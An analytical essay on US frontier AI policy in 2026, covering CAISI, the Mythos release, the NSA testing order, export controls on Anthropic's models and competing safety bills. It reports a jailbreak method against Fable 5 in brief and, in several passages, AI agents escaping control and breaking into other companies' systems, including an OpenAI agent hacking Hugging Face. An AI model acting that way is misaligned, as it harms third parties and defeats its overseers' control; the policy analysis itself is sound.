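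In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the agreements cover joint research and testing before and after release, and that they build on earlier partnerships, renegotiated to match Lutnick's directives. The agreements also let CAISI test models in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). Testers there can use secret knowledge about weapons or hacking to set harder tasks. But outsiders can't check results that the testers may not publish.

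CAISI was poorly equipped for this larger role. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since.

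### The Mythos release

Also in April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's developers have not discovered. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* says the model could reportedly do this in every major operating system and web browser. Defenders can fix a flaw once the model finds it, but an attacker with the same model could exploit it first.

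Anthropic therefore did not release Mythos to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to a small number of organisations that run critical infrastructure and committed $100 million to help them secure their systems. The restriction looked fragile when reports emerged that same month that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos.

Just Security argued that the real problem was relying on a company's goodwill, since no regulator could have required the restricted release or stopped a wider one. It called for a public authority with the power to pause dangerous releases. RUSI's commentary treated the episode as less of a break with the past. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 to give people time to study its effects, and some observers dismissed the secrecy around Mythos as publicity. But Anthropic was now also choosing which banks, utilities or governments could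 protect themselves first. Anthropic widened access on 2 June, the day Trump signed an order that gave the government a role in such choices.

### The order of 2 June 2026

The order is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It does not mention Mythos, but its testing provisions deal only with the kind of ability that Mythos had shown. They work as follows:

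1. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, must develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
2. They must set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting CISA, two White House officials and, where appropriate, others from the Pentagon.
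3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
5. Participation is voluntary. Nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

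The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait much longer. The order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with industry to find software flaws and coordinate repairs.

The order gave the key decision to the NSA, an intelligence agency, and does not mention CAISI, the civilian body that had built up the government's relationships with the labs. The three agencies had to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, when they designed the system, but Commerce is not among those the NSA director must consult about a particular model.

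There are good reasons to involve the NSA. It knows more than any civilian agency about how foreign governments break into computers, and some of what it knows has to stay secret. Publishing the tests could also show attackers what to aim for and let developers train their models to pass. But the NSA breaks into foreign systems itself, so it sometimes benefits from unfixed flaws. It also reportedly uses Mythos, so it isn't an independent judge of Anthropic's models, even if its engineers are the best available.

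Companies may also find voluntary participation hard to refuse. The government can favour cooperative companies when it awards contracts, research money and access to classified work, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out. The law firm McDermott said in *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) that the voluntary terms might evolve into a standard of care. In a negligence suit, a court might then ask why a developer had skipped a review that its competitors accepted.

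The bar on licensing is also narrow. This part of the order does not authorise licensing, but the government keeps its existing powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### The export-control directive

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It was built on Mythos 5, a more capable model for cybersecurity work, and had added safeguards against misuse. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June the company received the letter in which Lutnick told it to suspend all access to both models by "any foreign national", including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, because that was the only way it could be sure of complying at once.

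The government usually applies export controls to chips, software or technical designs that leave the country. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation and advised AI companies to consider whether they needed a way to check their users' nationality. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the directive unprecedented.

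The letter cited technologies "essential to the national security of the United States", according to RUSI, but did not give specific reasons. Most of the public explanation comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials had told the company, only verbally, about a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to do something that its safeguards should prevent. The method was mainly to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Researchers at Amazon produced the report behind this, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

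Anthropic said that the demonstration had found a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It also said that the US government, the British institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before the release without finding a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic had an incentive to play down the jailbreak, but the government did not publish evidence that would let outsiders judge how serious it was.

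A brief suspension could still have been reasonable, because a company cannot undo an attack and officials may have known things they could not disclose. The focus on nationality is harder to defend, because a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal and, if the safeguards had failed, the risk came from the model rather than the nationality of its users.

The government eased the restrictions in stages, letting Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to selected government organisations on 26 June and lifting the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic promised the Commerce Department that it would look for security risks and address them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). These promises are sensible, but as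 summarised they don't explain why foreigners could safely use the models on 1 July and not on 12 June. Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) that it remained unclear what technical changes Anthropic had made.

Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". That is close to preclearance, which the June order explicitly did not authorise. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted customers at the government's request. The government did not need to issue a formal directive, and after what had happened to Anthropic, a competitor could easily imagine what might happen if it refused.

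### What review was available

Two courts reviewed Anthropic's supply chain designation, but an export-control decision is much harder to contest. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging federal agencies in court. A company can ask the Commerce Department to reconsider, and it can still argue that an order is unconstitutional. If the directive relied on the 2018 act, as its wording suggests, Anthropic would have had few ways to get a judge to examine the evidence about the jailbreak.

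The June order did not help either, because it states that it creates no enforceable rights against the government. Anthropic complied and negotiated instead, and the models were back within three weeks, whereas the litigation over the supply chain designation was still going on in December. But negotiating left no public ruling on when the government may withdraw a model, so the next company will have none to rely on.

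Anthropic agreed in principle that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but said they should do so through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline at the start of August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Among other things, they wanted to keep comparing versions of a model with users during development without government interference, and the White House reportedly agreed.

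On 4 August officials showed the finished framework to selected companies but did not let them scan or photograph it. According to people briefed on the meetings, cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models, which companies do not let others download, if they have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition, and one person told Axios in September that the government was in effect telling developers they would know a frontier model when they made one.

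During the 30-day review, the government must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log their access. These rules protect the company's property and reduce the risk of theft, a real concern after the unauthorised access to Mythos. Officials from several agencies take part in the review, so no single office is clearly answerable for the result.

On 3 August five Democratic senators asked how the government would classify a model as a security risk, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days. The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

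Smaller AI companies also had a commercial complaint. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that critics feared Washington was quietly deciding which companies got a head start. A company that took no part in the August discussions could not prepare for the rules. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank that generally opposes regulation, objected that outsiders could not see the criteria or learn who the trusted partners were, which was much the same criticism that supporters of more AI regulation made.

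The government could keep the hacking tests secret and still disclose which officials make the decision, how many models they have reviewed and how a company can appeal. None of this would help an attacker. The Treasury's SWIFT programme is at least as sensitive, yet its published joint reviews include similar figures.

### What remains for CAISI

Soon after Trump signed the June order, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the order into effect. The Wall Street Journal first reported this, citing unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI continue its work and publish it where possible. His letter, *CAISI Letter* (2026), praises the NSA's expertise and suggests that the agency and CAISI work together.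 He pointed out that CAISI's published findings on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid insecure Chinese models.

Some of CAISI's work continued during the pause. NIST's list of CAISI's work includes an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June, and an entry on GLM-5.3, which followed in August. It also includes new guidance and joint work with the British institute. The Associated Press wrote in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, which is too sweeping as a description of all its output. The restriction appears to have applied mainly to American models, the ones most people in the United States use.

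CAISI still leads the government's unclassified evaluations of national security risks. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks it developed with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). CAISI is also taking comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", or how much a model improves what a person can do.

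CAISI's independence within the government has shrunk too. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage CAISI. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

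Some people think this could bring CAISI more influence and money, which it badly needs. Critics fear that officials will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. CAISI has always belonged to a department whose job includes promoting American business, so it never had the independence of a court. But an informal reporting line makes interference harder to detect, since nobody has to issue a written instruction. In 2020 outsiders could see that the White House was delaying the FDA's vaccine guidance, partly because the agency was following a formal process.

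### The Super Intelligence Force

By September, AI systems had repeatedly escaped their makers' control, and public anxiety was growing. Trump hosted the leaders of the main AI companies at the White House and asked for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary accord. His administration has not said how it will check whether the companies comply.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, also has a leading role, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The other members include the defense secretary and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *Trump names national intelligence director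 Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) adds Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic.

The Force coordinates federal policy and reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It has 120 days, until February 2027, to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. Its remit includes consulting consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies, so it isn't purely a security body. But an intelligence chief leads it, and two members come from the Pentagon, which buys the labs' models. None of the members named in these reports runs a body that tests AI for safety.

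The Force had started work by 16 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that day that the Force had told labs to report incidents and warned them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The warning goes further than self-policing, but a task force cannot fine a company for ignoring it. In November the White House said Trump had formally established the Force and asked his council of science advisers for a separate report on AI's risks.

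### Which risks the tests cover

The new system focuses on hacking, the only ability the June order tells the NSA to measure. CAISI also covers biological and chemical weapons and looks for hidden dangers in Chinese models. These priorities are sensible because the harm could be enormous and testers can measure at least some of the relevant skills directly.

Open models fall outside the framework even if they are as capable as closed ones. CAISI can assess them, but usually only after release, when anyone can download them and no government can recall them. The exclusion may be partly practical, since the United States cannot expect a Chinese company to submit a model for a 30-day review. It also exempts American companies' open models, and the framework expressly says it does not restrict such models after release.

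Neither the order nor CAISI's mandate provides for testing whether a model discriminates against job applicants, harms children who confide in it or helps the government watch its own citizens. Other agencies and courts can deal with some of these harms under existing law, and a small testing centre can't do everything. But security agencies have little reason to look for such harms, and they might themselves use a model to watch citizens.

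The most surprising gap concerns AI systems that act against their developers' wishes. In 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had breached other companies' systems, in Meta's case during safety testing. The NSA's benchmark can show that a model is able to breach systems, which is different from showing whether it will do so without being told to.

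The review may also come too late. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible so that testers would have a realistic version, but a model that breaks out during training or early testing may already have done damage by then. According to Axios, the August framework had no process for publicly reporting incidents that happen before release. CAISI has since drafted practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, but companies don't have to follow them.

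## Does a security framing weaken AI safety regulation?

The American AI testing system set up in June 2026 is voluntary, relies on secret criteria and covers only hacking. Some critics blame limits like these on the security framing, because it puts security agencies in charge and brings in their methods. Others reply that a government opposed to regulation would have done nothing if AI had not looked like a security threat. A third group thinks the framing matters less than whether Congress passes a law.

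### The case that it does

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of an arms race with China has let AI companies replace established safety standards with weaker ones of their own. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. They begin with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later pioneered risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, engineers should estimate how likely a technology is to kill people, and public institutions should decide how much of that risk to accept. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in routine life.

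Engineers turn these limits into targets for particular systems. The strictest of the usual grades allows a safety system to fail at most once in 10,000 times it is needed. The maker then writes a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a specific job in a specific setting. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI labs have kept the term but changed its meaning. Google DeepMind's safety framework used safety cases to help set targets, although a safety case is supposed to show that a system meets an existing target. Other labs use safety cases to try to show that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", but they don't define the phrase or say how small the chance must be.

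They make a similar complaint about general tests of a model's abilities. Aviation regulators certify an aircraft design against requirements for that type of aircraft. A high score on a set of puzzles is much weaker evidence of whether a model will pick the wrong target in a war. Yet the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which studied how the military could use such models, relied on general tests. Company secrecy and military classification make it hard for outsiders to notice the problem.

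This argument about the use of AI in weapons is strong, but two parts of it are weaker. Khlaaf and Myers West present Cold War nuclear safety as a standard that AI companies are abandoning, but the history makes that standard look less solid. The Atomic Energy Commission approved a risky reactor near Detroit in 1956, partly because of the race with the Soviet Union, and later tried to hide worrying cooling tests. This does support their claim that arms races lower standards. They also dismissed fears about AI systems acting on their own as speculative. In 2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other companies' systems, so a safety regime now has to cover that risk too.

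RUSI's commentary adds a drawback for other countries. When the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models in June, American allies saw that they could lose access overnight. A group of British companies, including the arms maker BAE Systems, had just announced plans for a "fully sovereign" model. A policy meant to control dangerous models may push countries that can't afford their own towards open Chinese models, which no American agency can restrict.

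### The case that security is the feasible route

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, has written at length about the harms of government secrecy, but he wants more secrecy for the most advanced AI. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) compares the leading labs to private nuclear facilities. He cites a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which described attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000 and warned that Chinese intelligence could probably already steal the labs' most valuable work.

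Arnold would leave low-risk models almost unregulated. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to undergo safety evaluations, disclose more and protect their most sensitive assets. For high-risk models, he wants government-audited data centres, security clearances for staff, and a system for classifying the models and the methods behind them as state secrets. He thinks this security framing could win over defence-minded lawmakers who would vote against ordinary regulation, especially if the government shared the cost.

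Events in 2026 partly support his view. In March the administration published a policy framework that aimed to discourage Congress from overseeing frontier AI, according to Just Security. By early June, after the Mythos announcement, Trump had ordered a testing system. But politicians also respond to concerns other than security. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor, who said voters in the November midterms showed that they were "unhappy about AI". Probably few of those voters were thinking about security risks such as stolen model weights.

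Arnold is right to worry about theft, but a model protected from theft may still malfunction or escape its developer's control. Classifying its methods would also exclude many of the researchers who might find such faults.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued more modestly in a 2025 blog post that comprehensive legislation might be years away, and that agencies could meanwhile share expertise that companies lack. The National Nuclear Security Administration, for example, was already testing Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. CSET also wanted companies to publish the principles they train their models to follow, and wanted the law to protect whistleblowers. It warned that excessive secrecy could cause mistrust abroad.

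This version adds security expertise without giving security agencies the final say, so it avoids most of the objections to Arnold's. The agencies might not accept such a limited role. In 2026 the same nuclear administration was withholding safety documents about its own weapons plants from an independent board.

### The case that a law matters more

Without a law, each company has to bargain with the government alone. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in June 2026, describes *soft nationalisation*, in which the state gradually gains control over private labs without owning them. First it asks for information, such as test results and incident reports, and then it sets conditions on training and release. Later it may bring labs into classified projects and give them priority for chips and power. An outright takeover becomes a serious option only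 if these steps fail or a crisis occurs.

Both parties have taken early steps. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require developers of powerful models to share safety test results. The Cairo Review argues that White House officials, intelligence agencies, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business improvised a decision in the June dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 because nobody had clear authority over the model's release. It predicts that such episodes will increase government control more than legislation will.

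The concept describes 2026 well but is too broad. By this definition, the Food and Drug Administration has taken the first two steps towards nationalising drug companies, since it demands their data and decides what they can sell. The important difference is that a statute limits what the FDA can ask for and sets out the requirements in advance.

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, compare the government's approach to the shortcuts programmers take to finish software on time, which save work now but make the next change harder. Governments build up "regulatory debt" when they apply laws written for other purposes and industries to a new technology. The measures against Anthropic fit this description because they relied on supply-chain and export-control laws. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to rebuild the rules and create a new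 expert agency.

Just Security proposes letting such an agency test a model before release and keep it off the market if it crosses a threshold already set in law. The agency could not interfere while the company was still training and refining the model. This power would have covered a wide release of Mythos, but not the models that broke into other companies' systems during testing.

### Accidents, secrecy and timing

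The three positions differ partly over whether security agencies would look for accidents and loss of control as well as misuse. CSET thinks they could. It wants the Department of Homeland Security to prepare for emergencies in which people lose control of an AI system, and defence research agencies to study how to disrupt rogue AI agents. The June order doesn't give the NSA any such task.

Moving the tests from the NSA to CAISI, a civilian agency, would not solve a technical problem. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) went through OpenAI's June proposal for a federal law line by line and found that experts have no agreed way to measure loss of control or an AI system's progress towards improving itself. Tests for loss of control would also miss much of what worries Khlaaf and Myers West, such as a model that misidentifies a vehicle while following its instructions.

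Like security agencies, OpenAI defines safety narrowly. Its proposal covers catastrophic risks but leaves out privacy, discrimination and fraud. Khan calls this defensible because catastrophic risks include the worst harms. But it also suits the company, because the government would do much of the work on catastrophic risks, while the omitted harms are the ones that impose continuing costs on a business selling AI products.

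Most of these writers accept some secrecy but would limit it. RUSI accepts that governments will classify some details but wants common, published rules for access. CSET would let the government keep new capabilities quiet for a time while officials prepare. Arnold is the exception, because he would classify the technology itself. Khan suggests that a developer could publish a version of its company report with sensitive passages removed and give the full text to a regulator, who would check what had been left out.

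There is little evidence so far on whether security measures displace legislation or prepare the way for it. Two days after Trump signed the June order, two members of Congress released a draft AI law they had been negotiating across party lines. The order evidently did not stop them, but it didn't prompt their negotiations either, since those had begun earlier. By early December, Congress had still passed no general law on frontier AI safety.

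### Europe's published powers

The European Union already has such a law. Under its AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If an evaluation raises serious concerns about a risk across the EU, the Commission can order the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict or withdraw the model, and can fine it for refusing. Developers can challenge these decisions in the EU's courts. The enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

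The Act is clearer about procedure than about the standard companies must meet. Just Security pointed out in April that it requires companies to reduce serious risks without specifying by how much or how to measure the reduction. The companies therefore decide what level of risk is acceptable, at least at first. Khlaaf and Myers West make the same objection to the labs' voluntary frameworks, so a published law does not automatically provide the risk limits they want.

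RUSI also says that labs are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. Companies may show more to Britain's AI Security Institute because it can't punish anyone. A regulator with stronger powers may therefore start with less information, unless it is willing to use those powers to get it.

The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because the EU's treaties leave national security to member states. It still covers a general-purpose model on the civilian market if an army also buys it, but not a targeting system that a company builds on that model solely for the army. The Act therefore does not cover the uses that most concern Khlaaf and Myers West, or the ones Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over.

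### State laws and the attempts to override them

In the United States, state governments acted first. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Both require developers to disclose information about what their frontier models can do, but neither lets officials stop a release. SB 53 focuses on disasters that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and requires developers to report how they manage those risks. California's legislature had earlier passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety evaluations and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

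The White House and the largest companies want one set of federal rules to override these laws, an approach called *preemption*. They have a reasonable case, since a model is the same product in every state and different definitions in each would add cost without adding safety. The dispute is about what the public gets in exchange. The administration's March framework offered little, because it opposed both state regulation and federal oversight. June's bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws for three years. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

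OpenAI proposed copying the main requirements of the state laws into federal law before overriding them. Khan's main objection is that Congress can cancel a state law in a day, but CAISI may need years to develop the tests that would replace it, so companies might face neither set of rules in the meantime. Congress could avoid this gap by delaying preemption until the federal tests were ready.

OpenAI's plan would require CAISI to evaluate each new model before release but would not let it block one. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. CAISI has a small budget, so it could miss deadlines often.

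### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, came out of the June draft. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July as a stand-alone measure focused on frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is an original cosponsor. The bill's requirements vary with the size of the developer. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists requirements for published descriptions of models, plans for managing risk, independent audits and reports of serious incidents. None of these requirements by itself lets an official stop a model's release.

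The bill is still stronger than the state laws in one respect, because outside auditors would check what companies report. It would override state laws on frontier AI but leave other state laws, such as those on child safety, in place.

Its supporters also make a security argument. *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (Ripon Advance, 2026) reports that Trahan named threats to national security and to safety together when she presented the earlier draft. Legislators can evidently use security to win votes without asking an intelligence agency to regulate AI. This supports Arnold's political argument but weakens his case for treating labs like military sites.

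### Anthropic's leaked draft

In June Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Politico published a draft bill on 16 October that the company had been circulating in Congress, and its approach was quite different. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describe how it would work:

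1. Outside evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each lab and its models. The lab may pay them, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result.
2. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill must tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
3. To block a model, Commerce must convince a federal court that it poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.
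4. The court decides without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators. It must consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

Hashim called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators would need no licence, so they might compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding assessments. Commerce could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the court would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. But Hashim found the draft better than FRONTIER at protecting models from theft and dealing with models that escape containment.

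Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft did not contain everything the company wanted. He promised to revise its language on state laws, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Mowshowitz (2026) still objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He argued that a company that circulates a bill shows lawmakers what it would settle for, and that Anthropic's draft set too low a standard.

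Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved after the June directive against its models. Under the draft, officials would have needed to prove their case, and the public evidence about Fable 5 would probably not have been enough. But the same test would apply to a truly dangerous model, and officials might have only days to prove that a disaster was imminent. A better law could let them suspend a release briefly and then require them to justify the suspension in court.

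### Amodei's November plan

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development in September. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation much stronger than his company's October draft. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would check for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. The government could block a model's training and internal use as well as its release, through "a well-defined administrative process" (quoted in Stanton). Evaluators inside each lab would have roughly the same access as employees.

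The power over training and internal use fills a gap in Just Security's proposal, since a model can do damage before its developer tries to sell it. Amodei also wants a "speed limit" on AI that helps build better AI. A developer would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. He suggests a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period for itself, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that cites Reuters. He also wants legislation to limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

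The outline leaves out much of what these powers need to work. "Unacceptable risk" needs a definition, and an administrative process protects a company only if someone independent can review the result. Still, the government had cut this business off without a public explanation, and the business was now proposing that officials be able to stop its training runs.

The main designs now differ most clearly in who assesses a model and who can stop it.

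| Design | Who assesses the model | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| US order of June 2026 | Federal agencies, on secret criteria | Nobody under the order |
| EU AI Act | The developer, with checks by the AI Office | The European Commission |
| California and New York laws | The developer | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer and independent auditors | No such power among the listed duties |
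| OpenAI's June proposal | CAISI | Nobody |
| Anthropic's October draft | Registered evaluators | A federal court |
| Amodei's November outline | Agencies or licensed testers | The government, by an administrative process |

### Whose capture?

David Sacks, a member of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The charge usually means that a large company is seeking rules its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. It has some merit here. Khan warned that audits and compulsory tests could make it expensive for start-ups to enter the frontier market, depending on which companies the law covers and who pays. A limit on the whole industry's pace could also help whichever company is ahead. Karpf (2026) noted in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Anthropic was ahead.

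Other parts of the plan would hurt the leading company most. During a waiting period, for example, the company with the best model would lose the most useful research assistant. The power to block releases would also apply to Anthropic. If Anthropic were mainly trying to protect its position, its October draft would have done so with much less harm to itself.

Karpf questioned whether the AI industry should regulate itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, argued that Trump was foolish to reject regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not write it. Both writers share Sacks's suspicion of the companies and want more government action because of it. Their advice is easier to follow if officials have their own experts. Otherwise legislators will keep starting from companies' drafts.

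RUSI fears capture by the government, which is nearly the opposite problem. A clear statute would reduce that danger because every company could cite the same limits. Companies could still influence the people who write those limits, so public consultation and reasons for each decision would still matter.

### China and the limits of a slowdown

Amodei would combine a domestic slowdown with stronger controls on chip exports to China. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) called this a step in the right direction but not enough. He thinks making very advanced AI safe would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants a pause and an attempt to negotiate a slowdown with Beijing.

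The security framing makes such a deal with China harder. The Cairo Review criticises Anthropic for combining the claim that AI needs strong safety rules with the claim that the United States and its labs must stay ahead of China. The more dangerous AI appears, the stronger the case for denying it to China, and the more likely Beijing is to treat American safety standards as a way to exclude China. The article finds more promise in a suggestion by OpenAI's Chris Lehane that the United States use its lead to build a global system of AI governance that might include China. Amodei argues that democracies can't let authoritarian states build the most powerful AI first. Both views are hard to test, but a country that will slow down only while it is ahead limits how much safety work it can do.

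### What could pass in 2027

The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both houses, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that any bill must survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. He hopes this constraint will produce a narrow law. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs, told Newsweek that Trump's administration would veto anything Congress enacted, and that a bipartisan majority large enough to override the veto was possible but unlikely.

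Parthasarathy was more hopeful about Republican support. She expected legislators to concentrate on national security and the danger of AI breaking into banks and governments. That would fit both Arnold's prediction that a security framing wins votes and the critics' fear that it narrows the resulting laws. She also saw some hope for a national privacy law, which would address harms that a bill about catastrophic risk leaves out.
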